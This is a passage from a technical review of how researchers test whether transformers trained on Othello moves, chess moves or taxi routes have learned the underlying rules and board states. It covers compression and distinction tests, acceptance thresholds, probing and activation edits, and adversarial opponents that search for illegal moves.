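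The ablations, experiments that vary one setting at a time, cover only taxi models, so they do not show how the championship model's scores would change under different settings. Settings that suit a street map do not always suit Othello. At ε = 0.10, a perfect predictor of random games would reject every move in any position with more than ten legal moves, because each move would have a probability of at most 1/11. Under top-p with p = 0.90, it would leave out at least one legal move in the same positions.

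Within a suitable range, the choice of ε should matter fairly little for the synthetic model. A perfect predictor of random games gives every legal move a probability of at least 1.7%, and Cao and colleagues found that the synthetic model's probability of making an illegal move stays low throughout the game, reaching about 7% at move 58. If most positions have a gap between the probabilities of the least likely legal move and the most likely illegal one, any threshold inside that gap accepts the same moves.

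On tournament games, the championship model's top-ranked move is illegal 5.17% of the time. In those positions, any threshold ε low enough to accept a legal move also accepts the illegal move ranked above it. A different ε might raise the model's scores, perhaps by a lot, but no ε would make its accepted moves match the legal ones in every position.

Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold "ad hoc" and avoid it by checking only the one move the model picks. Another way to avoid it would be to check, for each prefix, whether the model gives every legal move a higher probability than every illegal one. A perfect predictor of expert play would pass this check wherever experts have some chance of playing each legal move, however small that chance is for bad moves.

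### Learning only legal moves, or all of them

A model is unsound if it breaks the rules and incomplete if it rules out legal moves, which can happen when it prefers other moves. Balogh and Jelasity define soundness by the move the model picks, but soundness and completeness can also describe the suffixes a model accepts. A model that recovers the game is both sound and complete. A perfect predictor of expert moves is sound, because it gives illegal moves no probability, but at ε = 0.01 it is incomplete.

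Gold's 1967 result, which led Balogh and Jelasity to look only for soundness, is about learning languages from examples. In his setting, an adversary chooses a language from a list that the learner knows, and shows the learner every string in it, one at a time and in any order. After each string, the learner guesses which language the adversary chose. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on. The learner never sees an illegal string labelled as illegal, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right.

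*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains why this can be impossible, using sets of integers instead of strings. In a simplified version of the argument, the list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner answers "from 0 upwards". The learner must eventually give this answer, or it would fail if that were the correct set. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner answers "from −1 upwards", and does the same with −2, −3 and so on forever. It eventually shows every integer, so the correct answer is "all integers", but the learner has given a wrong answer infinitely many times.

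Generating valid examples is much easier. A learner that always outputs one more than the largest number it has seen is right whichever set the adversary chose. But it never outputs anything below the first number it saw, even if all the integers are valid, so in the terms used for game models it is sound but incomplete.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any countable list of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce only valid strings that it has not seen before. One such list contains all the infinite languages that finite automata accept. To stay valid, the learner may have to draw on an ever narrower part of the language, which they describe as a tension between validity and breadth. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) also notes that the definition requires the output to be consistent with the language but lets the learner leave some strings out altogether.

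Neither result strictly applies to Othello. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume infinite languages, since a learner would otherwise run out of new strings, but Othello has only finitely many legal sequences. Gold's obstacle also disappears when the language is finite. A learner could guess that the legal sequences are the ones it has seen so far, and it would be right once it had seen them all. In practice it would never see them all, because there are about 24.6 million ways to play the first ten moves and the synthetic model's training set has only 20 million games. If a legal move never follows a certain prefix in the data, a learner can only infer that it is legal by generalizing from other positions.

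Next-move legality is an estimate of soundness only, but the two distinction scores each reflect both soundness and completeness, because they compare what the model accepts after one prefix with what it rejects after another.

| Error | Property it violates | Directly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an illegal suffix after s₁ | soundness | precision |
| Rejects a legal suffix after s₁ | completeness | recall |
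| Accepts an illegal suffix after s₂ | soundness | recall |
| Rejects a legal suffix after s₂ | completeness | precision |

A model that is sound but incomplete can therefore lose points on both scores, as the predictor in the opening example did. Low recall could equally come from a model that accepts illegal moves. To distinguish the two cases, a tester would have to count rejected legal moves and accepted illegal moves separately, but Vafa and colleagues report only the combined scores for Othello.

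The compression test measures neither soundness nor completeness. The program that always plays the best move is sound but incomplete, and the uniform Connect-4 model is complete but unsound, yet both pass every case.

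## What a failed compression test says about the internal state

In a failed compression case, a model accepts a move after one prefix and rejects it after another prefix that reaches the same state. The model may represent the two prefixes as different states from the start, or it may represent them as the same state and lose track of the position during the continuation.

Vafa and colleagues write that the championship model does not group together most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, which suggests that the model already treats the openings differently when they reach that board. The score is also consistent with a difference that arises later. Suppose the first mismatch comes at move 40 of a suffix, after 39 legal moves. Adding those 39 moves to each opening gives two longer sequences that lead to the same board as each other, and the model treats these differently. The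 mismatch does not show whether the model already treated the original openings differently.

Whether the error comes at the start of a suffix or later, the model has not recovered the automaton, because recovery requires correct predictions on suffixes of every length. An error at the start suggests that the model has no reliable representation of the state, while a later error is compatible with a good representation that breaks down under some conditions.

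### Where the taxi model loses its place

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the source of the failures in the taxi model trained on random walks, which passes about half of its compression cases. They first needed a way to read the taxi's location from the network's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal vector over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction representing that intersection. They then picked the intersection whose average was closest to the network's current vector. At layer 18 of 48, this was correct 99.7% of the time on routes they had not used to compute the averages.

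To check that the network uses this information, the researchers edited the information in 200 test scenes. In each scene, the taxi was at an intersection one move from its destination. They subtracted the direction for that intersection and added the direction for another one, also one move from the destination but requiring a different turn. The model then chose the correct turn for the substituted intersection in 93% of scenes. It did so in 8% of scenes when they used random intersections and never without an edit.

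With this method, both prefixes decoded to the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs examined from the compression test, including the 94 that failed. If confusion at the start caused even one in 20 failures, the chance of finding no such case among the 94 would be less than 1%.

The pairs that failed usually had distant destinations.

| Distance to destination (moves) | Pairs passed | Pairs failed |
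|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 13 | 5 |
| 21–40 | 28 | 17 |
| 41–60 | 9 | 40 |
| 61 or more | 2 | 32 |

The same held in the experiment that changed only the destination. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but both prefixes decoded correctly in 419 of the 420 combinations of pair and destination, so the extra failures must come from what happened afterwards.

Across the seven distance bands, compression and the rate of illegal moves correlate at −0.957. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on seven averages and both quantities get worse with distance. Median continuation length, which also changes with distance, correlates with compression at about −0.75 over the same bands.

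An intervention gives better evidence that location errors cause some of the failures. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection to the network's activations at layer 11, both when sampling continuations and when checking them. Strengthening the location signal this way raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, removing about 35% of the failures. Because the edit supplies the right location from outside, it would probably also help a model that had confused the prefixes at the start, so the evidence that the error arises in the continuation comes from the decoding results.

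The remaining failures have no established cause. Some may come from legal moves with probabilities close to the acceptance threshold. Others may come from differences in the internal state that a reading of the current intersection does not capture. The network relies on its record of earlier positions, and erasing that record reduced the share of correct location readings from 100% to 15%. Two routes to the same intersection leave different records, so the internal state differs between them even when the current location is right in both.

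### Overlapping signals

Beckmann and colleagues trace the location errors to interference between the signals for different intersections. The network represents each position in a sequence as a vector of 1,600 numbers, but 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation in the directions for 4,516 intersections. So many directions cannot all be perpendicular in so few dimensions, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°. Researchers call this crowded storage superposition.

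A short calculation shows why crowding makes the model vulnerable to noise. Let w be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and let c be the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of a wrong one. The signal registers with strength w on the true direction and cw on the wrong one. If noise adds n₁ to the true reading and n₂ to the wrong one, the wrong intersection comes out ahead when

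n₂ − n₁ > (1 − c)w.

For an angle of 48.1°, c is about 0.67. The signal strength at the end of the tested prefixes was typically around 430, so noise would have to favour the neighbour by more than about 140. In the worst failures on routes the model generated, the median strength was 171, so a difference of about 57 would be enough.

The signal drops most sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of the states in training routes meet both conditions. A random walk tends to end near where it began, and the training routes typically started 9 moves from their destination. Destinations picked at random are a median of 32 moves away, so a test that uses them puts the model in situations that its training hardly covered.

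The researchers reproduced the errors by weakening the signal and adding noise in states where the model had located the taxi correctly, which led it to make illegal moves. They also repaired the errors from the compression test by removing the noise or restoring the signal, which lowered the probability of an illegal move in every kind of failure they identified.

The model tends to represent intersections that have the same legal turns with similar directions, so a small error usually leaves the next move legal. The median wrong intersection shared all its legal turns with the true one when the model recovered, and none in the worst failures.

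About 28% of a set of 21,000 continuations left the street map. After an illegal turn, the taxi has no true location, so no rule keeps the model's later predictions consistent between the two prefixes. One illegal turn may therefore produce many mismatches in a row.

### Models trained on shortest paths

Later errors do not explain every failure. The same decoding method found the current intersection only 19% of the time in the taxi model trained on shortest paths and 21% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. Editing the location signal also had little effect in these two models. The edits produced the intended turn in more than half of the test scenes for only 14.9% and 16.9% of intersections, compared with 94.0% in the random-walk model.

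Beckmann and colleagues did not examine individual compression failures in the shortest-path models, so the share that began with a confused prefix is unknown. But a network with such a poor location signal could easily represent two routes to the same intersection differently from the start, which would fit the models' compression scores of 0.10 and 0.05.

The linear probe that Vafa and colleagues trained on the shortest-path model was right 91% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with 19%. A trained probe can pick up information that simple averages miss, but on the random-walk model the averages did slightly better than a trained probe. The weak effect of the edits also suggests that the averages do not capture what the shortest-path models use to choose a turn.

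The shortest-path models can produce valid routes partly because they have learned something besides location. All three taxi models contain a signal for the compass direction of the destination, and changing that signal changes where the taxi goes. On familiar routes, an accurate direction signal and some information about which turns usually follow which may be enough to produce a valid route.

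The order in which a network learns may also matter. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk model through training and found that signals for legal turns and for the destination's direction developed before the signal for precise location. The network first grouped intersections with the same legal turns, then learned to distinguish the intersections within each group. A model trained on too little data, or on data that is too uniform, might never complete the later stage.

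### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues found in a random-label experiment that Othello models also group states by their legal next moves. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of 100 small datasets of 100 labelled examples and compared the labels the copies gave to new sequences.

They then divided the pairs of different boards into those that share the same legal next moves and those that don't. They did this for a transformer, two older recurrent networks and two versions of a newer design called Mamba. In all five, pairs with the same legal moves received matching labels more often than the other pairs, and the difference was statistically significant.

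Such grouping can preserve legality and still lose information. Suppose c1, c2 and c3 hold black discs, c4 holds a disc of uncertain colour, c5 is empty, and White is to move. White cannot capture anything in this column by playing c5. If c4 is white, the new disc touches another white disc, and if c4 is black, the black discs run to the edge with no white disc at the end. If c4's colour also makes no difference to White's moves along any other line, White has the same legal moves on both boards.

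After White plays elsewhere, the colour of c4 can decide whether Black may play c5. If c4 is white, Black captures it between c5 and c3, but if it is black, there is nothing to capture in the column. A model that had merged the two boards would get all of White's moves right but could be wrong about Black's on the next turn.

A finite automaton that merged two such states could not separate them later, because it keeps no record of the moves beyond its current state. A transformer can use the whole list of moves at every turn, so it can work out the colour of c4 later even if its representation did not clearly encode it when the colour made no difference.

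In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain why the representation tends to be vague. They trained a transformer on random Othello games and fitted linear probes to its activations. The probes were more accurate for squares that affected which next moves were legal than for other squares, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

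They then divided the training signal into three parts. The first comes from predicting the next move and measurably improved the representation only of squares that affected that move. The second comes from later predictions, which can use information the network calculated earlier in the sequence. The third arises because the network applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns for a turn when c4 matters also runs on turns when it doesn't. The second and third parts improved the representation of squares that had no effect on the next move, so the network learned these squares too, but less well.

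Two move orders that reach the same board always have the same legal moves, so grouping by legal moves does not by itself cause compression failures. It is a bigger problem for the distinction test, when two different boards share their legal moves. But a weak representation of one square could also affect compression. If the model represents c4 correctly after one move order and wrongly after the other, the error may stay hidden until the legality of c5 depends on c4. The mismatch would then appear late in the continuation, even though the model's representations differed from the start. This complication hardly arises with taxis, because an intersection is a single location rather than a set of 64 squares.

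### Testing the championship model on transposed openings

The evidence on taxis could support either of two explanations for the championship model's compression score of 0.00. The model may already misrepresent the board when the continuations begin. This is plausible because, like the shortest-path models, it learned from players who were choosing good moves, and it saw far fewer games than the synthetic model. Its board probe also gets about six squares wrong per position, even on tournament games. But the model could also represent both openings correctly and go wrong later, since the continuations run for about 50 moves and may soon reach positions that tournament players avoid.

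Crowding is less likely to be the cause in Othello. A network can describe the board with 188 directions, three for each of the 60 playable squares and two for each of the four central ones. All 188 could be perpendicular in the championship model's 512 dimensions, although the network also has other information to store.

Cao and colleagues infer from the compression and detour results that the championship model has probably memorized patterns in its training games, but their own experiments cover only the synthetic model. Memorizing whole games cannot explain the championship model's 94.83% legality, because the test games were not in its training set and few of them would match a training game to the end. A looser kind of memorization is more plausible. The model may have learned which moves tend to follow which in common openings, along with partial rules for tracking discs. It would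 then probably misrepresent the board when moves came in an unfamiliar order.

None of these studies examined the championship model's activations on transposed openings. An experiment to do so could combine the methods that already exist for taxis and Othello:

1. Collect pairs of openings that reach the same board with the same player to move. Separate the pairs in which both orders are common in tournament games from those in which at least one is rare.
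2. Train a board probe on the championship model using other games, then read the board after each of the two openings.
3. Do the same for openings that use the same moves but reach different boards, such as "f5 d6 c3 f4" and "f5 f4 c3 d6", which differ on d5 and e4.
4. Run the compression test and read both boards again after every move of each suffix, up to the first mismatch.
5. Edit the activations so that the probe reads the correct board after both openings, and repeat the compression test.

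If the two readings already differ at the end of the openings in most failed cases, the error is in how the model encodes the prefixes. The gap should be larger for rare move orders if Cao and colleagues are right about memorization. If the readings agree at first and diverge later, the championship model resembles the random-walk taxi model. If they agree up to the mismatch, that would point to the acceptance threshold, or to information in the move order about who is playing, rather than a mistake about the board.

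The comparison in step 3 is necessary because the probe makes mistakes of its own. It misreads 9.4% of squares, so if errors were independent, it would read only about 0.2% of boards without a mistake. If the test required two perfect readings, almost every pair would appear to fail. It is better to test whether the readings after a transposition are closer to each other than the readings after two openings that reach slightly different boards.

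A powerful probe has the opposite problem, because it might compute the same board from both move orders even if the network represents them differently. A linear probe would be safer, but the researchers would first have to check whether labelling discs as the current player's or the opponent's works as well on the championship model as on the synthetic one. The edit in step 5 would show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

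### What a pass leaves open

The synthetic model passes 98% of compression cases, but the test measures only its output. A table that listed every legal game separately, with its legal continuations, would also pass, even though it would store two move orders that reach the same position as unrelated entries. The synthetic model cannot contain such a table, because it has only 25.3 million parameters and there are about 24.6 million ways to play the first ten moves alone. It must reuse calculations across many sequences, but a pass does not show what those calculations are.

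Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, reports that a group of student researchers studied the synthetic model's individual neurons in mid-2024 and concluded that it computes the board state using many local rules rather than one general procedure. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs.

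That rule is often right, because a disc on A4 can capture B4 and C4 if D4 already belongs to the same player. It is wrong if the move captured discs along another line and B4, C4 and D4 all still belong to the opponent. Other rules then have to outweigh it. The student researchers conjectured that the whole board comes from such rules, and Mitchell notes that, as far as she knew, nobody had peer-reviewed the work.

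Mitchell doubted the first board probes, which had a hidden layer. The later linear probes persuaded her that the network encodes the board, especially after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result. But she does not think encoding the board is enough for the kind of world model that people have. She compares a large collection of local rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well without a simple account of how they move. Rules tied to particular squares would also help little on a 10×10 board, whereas a person who knows Othello could play on one immediately.

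The compression test cannot show whether a network uses local rules or a general procedure. In the transposition of c3 and c4, for example, Black captures d4 along a diagonal and a row, in either order. A network with separate rules for the two lines would pass if both orders led to the same predictions. The 2% of failures might be cases where the rules' effects differed slightly between the two orders, but no analysis has linked the failures to particular neurons.

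Passing the test is also weak evidence of how the model would handle a new task. In the random-label experiment, Vafa and colleagues measured how consistently a network gave the same label to different move orders that reached the same board, with 1 as a perfect score. They had trained each network on 20 million games, the same number used to train the synthetic model.

| Network | No Othello training | Trained on Othello |
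|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (RNN) | 0.228 | 0.632 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.438 | 0.563 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 |

Othello training helped the other four networks but made no measurable difference to the transformer. Vafa and colleagues did not run the compression test on this transformer, but on the smaller synthetic model. Training on the labels also changes a network, and 100 examples may be too few to bring out everything it has learned. Still, the comparison gives a reason to doubt that a transformer that predicts the same moves after two transposed openings will also treat them alike when it learns something else about the board.

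## Tests on chess models that search for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity test only whether a chess model is sound, so they don't need the acceptance threshold. A single illegal move after a legal prefix proves that the model is unsound.

In their test, an opponent program plays White and always moves legally. The model answers for Black with its top-ranked move, and the opponent succeeds if that move is illegal. Nobody could check every legal game, so the result depends on how well the opponent chooses its moves.

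### Five ways to choose White's moves

Balogh and Jelasity compare five opponents:

- The random opponent picks any legal move.
- The cooperative opponent plays the legal move that the model itself ranks highest for White.
- The detour opponent plays the legal move that the model ranks lowest, as in one version of the Othello detour test.
- The probe opponent plays the move after which a board probe misreads the board most badly.
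- The search opponent tries each legal move and looks at the model's possible replies.

After prefix s, the search opponent plays the legal move a with the largest value of

max m(b | sa), taken over all replies b that are illegal after sa.

Suppose the search opponent, playing White, has three legal moves, and the model's most likely illegal reply has a probability of 2% after the first, 5% after the second and 30% after the third. The opponent plays the third. If the model's most likely legal reply to that move has a probability of 40%, the model plays it, and the opponent searches again on its next turn. The search looks only one reply ahead, so it can miss errors that take several moves to set up. It is also slow, taking about half a minute per game on a powerful processor, compared with about a second for the random opponent.

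### Twenty-four models

The 24 models come from combining six sets of games with four training objectives. Three sets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

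All the models use the GPT-2 design with 86 million parameters, over three times as many as the Othello models. A move such as "e2e4" takes two tokens, one for the starting square and one for the destination, and a special token marks the end of the game. Two of the four training objectives are ordinary next-token prediction and a version that trains on all legal moves at once. The other two each add a board probe to one of these and train it together with the network.

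Most of the opponents and all the models are deterministic, so a given opening always leads to the same game. Balogh and Jelasity therefore started from 1,000 different ten-move openings taken from each model's training games.

### High legality and frequent failure

The models trained on the three largest datasets chose legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of positions in ordinary test games. The next table gives the share of games in which each opponent succeeded against four of the models trained on next-token prediction.

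| Training games | Next-move legality | Random | Cooperative | Detour | Probe | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 41.9% | 94.6% | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 40.8% | 84.1% | 77.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 17.2% | 51.6% | 54.1% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 10.7% | 28.7% | about 7% | about 6% | 38–39% |

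None of the models is sound, but more training data helped. Games against the search opponent lasted an average of 21 moves after the opening for the model trained on 500,000 random games, and 52 moves for the one trained on 10 million.

The 97.2% includes two kinds of rule violation. In 44.5% of games, the model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move. In another 50.2%, it predicted that the game was over when Black still had a legal move. The paper's breakdown doesn't cover the remaining 2.5%.

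Even 44.5% is far more than the model's ordinary error rate of 0.14% per move would produce. The model plays about 26 moves in a 52-move continuation, so at that rate about 4% of games would contain an illegal move. The search opponent therefore finds positions that ordinary test games seldom reach, where the model is more likely to play an illegal move.

A low success rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because a better opponent might succeed more often. Balogh and Jelasity also tried a search opponent that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of considering only the largest. It succeeded against the human-game model 48.1% of the time, compared with 38–39% for the original.

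### Detours and random moves

The detour opponent succeeded about as often as the random one, or less often. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that most low-probability moves are essentially random for the model, and conclude that testers need a stronger opponent.

In the paper's breakdown of failures, the detour opponent forced more illegal moves than the random opponent against all 12 models trained on random games. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move in 25.6% of games, compared with 9.3% for the random opponent. Its overall success rate is still no higher, because it causes fewer false endings and the breakdown leaves many failures unclassified.

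The gap also widens when the model samples from its four highest-ranked tokens instead of always taking the first. With this sampling, the detour opponent succeeds in 94.4% of games against the same model, and the random opponent in 70.3%. Low-probability detours are therefore a better test than their overall success rate against top-ranked moves suggests. The search opponent still does slightly better, at 95.8%.

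### Why the human-game model looks sounder

The model trained on human games made far fewer errors against the random opponent than any model trained on random games. This is probably partly because it plays better chess, so it can checkmate a random player sooner and has fewer chances to make an illegal move. Its games against this opponent lasted 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games.

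The two models make illegal moves at about the same rate per move played. The human-game model made an illegal move in 4.9% of its games, playing about 25 moves in each, and the random-game model did so in 9.3%, playing about 53. For each model, that is a little under two illegal moves per 1,000.

The human-game model's training data also makes it more likely to predict false endings, because about 70% of the games stopped before the rules required it, usually when a player resigned after a blunder. Against the cooperative opponent, the model predicted a false ending in 21.2% of games but made an illegal move in only 3.0%. Even a perfect predictor of human games would predict an ending whenever resignation was the most likely next event, so avoiding the acceptance threshold does not completely separate the rules from the players' habits.

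Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the human-game model kept steering games back towards familiar positions, and tested this by starting from random legal openings.

| Opponent | 10 moves from training games | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Cooperative | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Detour | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
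| Search | 38–39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

The search opponent's success rate more than doubled. Unfamiliar positions are the most likely cause, but the random openings are also longer than the training openings, so some of the increase could come from starting later in the game. Testing with human openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves would separate these effects.

### Random training games in chess and Othello

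The Othello results suggested that models learn the rules better from random games than from games between strong players. In chess, even models trained on random games were not sound. These results do not contradict each other, because chess has more complicated rules and the largest random chess set has half as many games as the synthetic Othello model's training set. The tests also differ, since Vafa and colleagues did not search for moves that would make the Othello models fail.

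The Othello and chess models can be compared more closely when they play against random moves. The synthetic Othello model finished 99% of its games legally when random moves replaced half of its own. The chess model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 9.3% of its games against the random opponent, not counting false endings.

The two chess datasets with 500,000 games each also allow a comparison of random and strong play at the same dataset size, which was not possible with the Othello models.

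| Measure | Random games | Millionbase games |
|---|---|---|
| Next-move legality | 96.34% | 96.40% |
| Any error against the random opponent | 95.4% | 82.3% |
| Illegal move against the random opponent | 60.9% | 72.4% |
| Illegal move against the cooperative opponent | 27.2% | 48.4% |

Training on random games gives an advantage in avoiding illegal moves, but not in overall success against the random opponent. The version of the search opponent that adds up probabilities beat both models in every game. The type of training game therefore makes some difference at this size, but neither type produces a model that is close to sound.

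### Training on all legal moves at once

The all-legal-moves objective replaces the player's move with a target computed from the rules. After "e2e4 e7e5", White has 29 legal moves spread over 12 pieces, and the target gives each piece's starting square a probability of 1/12. If the starting square is the king's, the only legal destination, e2, gets a probability of 1. If it is f1, each of the bishop's five legal destinations gets 1/5. The king's move therefore has a total probability of 1/12, and each bishop move has 1/60.

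A player has at most 16 pieces, and each piece can reach at most 27 squares, so a perfect predictor of this target gives every legal square a probability of at least 1/27, or 3.7%. Using a threshold of 1% per token, Balogh and Jelasity found that the objective brought the set of moves accepted by models trained on strong play closer to the set of legal moves.

However, the opponents succeeded more often against most of these models.

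| Training games | Objective | Next-move legality | Random opponent succeeds | Average game after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random | Next token | 99.86% | 67.3% | 107 moves |
| 10 million random | All legal moves | 99.85% | 87.4% | 131 moves |
| 16 million human | Next token | 99.85% | 10.7% | 50 moves |
| 16 million human | All legal moves | 99.98% | 91.4% | 132 moves |

Game length probably explains most of this apparent contradiction. When the training target gives all movable pieces the same probability, tiny errors determine which one the model ranks first. Because the target doesn't favor good moves, the model rarely wins quickly, and its games continue towards 150 moves, the longest in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity found that many models, especially those trained on large datasets with this objective, suddenly become unreliable beyond that length.

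The breakdown of errors fits this explanation. Illegal moves and false endings account for only 16.7 of the 91.4 percentage points for the human-game model in the last row. The paper presents these as the only two sources of success, so its breakdown may leave out failures beyond 150 moves.

Games against the search opponent show the benefit of training on all legal moves more clearly, because nearly all of them end in an error rather than a checkmate. With 10 million random training games, the model trained on all legal moves lasted 81 moves on average, and the next-token model lasted 52. With 500,000 games, the averages were 19 and 21, so there was no benefit.

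Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse at 150 moves as a sign that the models do not use an abstract board independent of game length. There may be a simpler explanation, because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the longest game. The network could represent the board well up to move 150 and still fail when it receives these untrained vectors.

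A second set of 24 models used the LLaMA design, which encodes token positions differently. These models could make some legal moves beyond move 150, especially when trained on all legal moves. But they were less sound overall, and most of their errors came before move 150, so the length limit cannot explain every failure.

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that labels for all the allowed next symbols make it possible to identify any automaton of limited size from valid examples alone. Learning one efficiently is still hard, as the bit-string construction showed.

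### Board probes and move prediction

If the chess models use the board that a probe reads, causing errors in the probe's readings should lead to illegal moves. The probe opponent did cause such errors, but it elicited illegal moves less often than the random opponent against the four next-token models in the first table. Against some models it also did worse than the cooperative opponent.

Even when this opponent got the model to play an illegal move, errors in the probe's reading of the board usually did not explain the move. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, only 14.4% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board as the probe read it.

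Training the probe together with the network made almost no difference to how well the network followed the rules. For the same dataset, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100% of squares, but the search opponent still got the network to make an illegal move in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without joint training. The network can therefore represent the board almost perfectly and still make illegal moves.

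Balogh and Jelasity also calculated how the network's final activations would have to change to improve the board reading, and how they would have to change to improve the move prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine between 0 and 0.034. This suggests that the two tasks rely on different parts of the activations.

The evidence is less decisive about whether the networks use a board. The probes read only the last layer, and the network may have used information about the board in earlier layers and already turned it into a list of likely moves. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular, so the angle shows little more than that there is no strong link in the final layer.

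According to the paper's abstract, the extracted boards have "no causal role" in most of the models. In Othello, however, Li and colleagues found that editing the board information changed the predicted moves. The chess experiments include no such edits, so the results may differ because of the layers and methods used, as well as the games.

### Illegal moves and confused states

The opponents measure soundness, and a model's soundness can differ from its results on the compression and distinction tests. Suppose a model tracks every piece correctly but treats castling out of check as legal for Black. An opponent can force an illegal move by giving check at the right moment. If the model makes the same mistake after every move order that reaches a position, it still passes the compression test.

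A model can also confuse two states without ever making an illegal move. For example, two chess positions may have the same pieces on the same squares and differ only in whether Black can still castle. A model that never castles could treat them alike and always choose a legal move. No opponent could expose the confusion, but the distinction test would detect it, because castling is a boundary suffix that the model rejects after both prefixes.

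Balogh and Jelasity sort the errors into types that give some indication of what went wrong. Moving a piece from an empty square, or moving an opponent's piece, suggests a mistake about the board. The most common errors include trying to move a piece that has no legal move, which could also come from a mistake about the rules. The search opponent led the models to make more of these rule-related errors than the other opponents did.

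### Scoring a wrong board by its legal moves

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) propose a score that distinguishes a model that has one pawn on the wrong square from one that has lost track of the whole game, since both may make an illegal move. They give a language model a list of chess moves, ask it to write out the resulting board, and compare the legal continuations of that board with those of the real one.

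Let S be the real board and S̃ the board the model writes. The tester generates continuations of m moves by choosing a random legal move at each turn. Precision is the share of continuations from S̃ that are legal from S, and recall is the share of continuations from S that are legal from S̃.

The two-column game with columns of height 3 shows how the scores depend on m. Suppose the real state is (2, 0), which leaves room for one more disc in the first column and three in the second, and the model writes (1, 1), which leaves room for two in each.

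| Length of continuation (m) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

These scores count the continuations that the two states share, which boundary precision and recall do not. A model that treats the states as the same gets a boundary recall of 0, but here it would get the maximum score at m = 1 and 0 at m = 4. These scores need no acceptance threshold, but the tester has to choose m.

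Long continuations are also hard to sample. If a fraction p of the moves stays legal at each turn, only a fraction pᵐ of m-move continuations stay legal throughout, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with m. Harang and colleagues instead estimate the share of moves that stay legal at each step and multiply the results, so the number of samples grows roughly with the square of m.

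GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, was tested on 10,000 Lichess games cut off after between 5 and 50 moves. With m = 4, average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. Random boards scored about 0.0008 after five moves, so the model's early boards were far better than guesses.

Harang and colleagues also write that the probability of a legal next move stayed close to one, which is hard to reconcile with a precision of 0.015. If each of the four moves had the same chance of staying legal, that chance would be about 35% (0.015^(1/4)). They may have measured the probability of a legal next move differently.

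The experiment tests a board that the model writes when prompted, and the result can depend on the prompt's wording. A model might also track the game well enough to choose its moves but make mistakes when writing out the position. Harang and colleagues accept that a wrong board does not prove that the model has failed to track the state.

*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) returns to scoring the exact board. Its benchmark uses 10 million real games and has a separate test set of random legal games to check whether a model can follow the rules outside ordinary play. An exact score does not depend on m, but a misplaced pawn lowers it as much as a completely wrong position does.

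### Scoring differences in probability

Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, keep the structure of the compression and distinction tests but compare probabilities directly. They define what it means for a model to match an automaton within two tolerances, ε and δ. (Their ε is separate from the acceptance threshold.) The model must meet two conditions:

1. After prefixes that reach the same state, its predictions must differ by no more than ε.
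2. After prefixes that reach different states, the probabilities it gives to suffixes that the automaton treats differently must differ by at least δ.

They call their measure of these differences Myhill–Nerode divergence, and apply it to transformers trained on synthetic languages.

This definition would treat some of the borderline cases in Othello more sensibly. In the invented example of adventurous and cautious players, the probabilities of d2 after the two move orders fell on either side of the 1% threshold. Compared directly, they differ by only 0.72 percentage points, which would probably be within a reasonable ε.

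The distinction example changes even more. After "f5 d6", the perfect predictor of tournament play accepted only four of the eight boundary suffixes. But every legal continuation from that board begins with one of the eight, so the predictor gives them a total probability of 1 after "f5 d6" and 0 after "f5 f4", the largest possible difference. A measure based on these totals would give the predictor full credit for distinguishing the boards, even though it assigns low probability to half of the suffixes.

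Totals can also hide errors. A model could rule out a legal continuation by giving one of the eight suffixes a probability of zero, and still score 1 if the probabilities of the other seven summed to 1.
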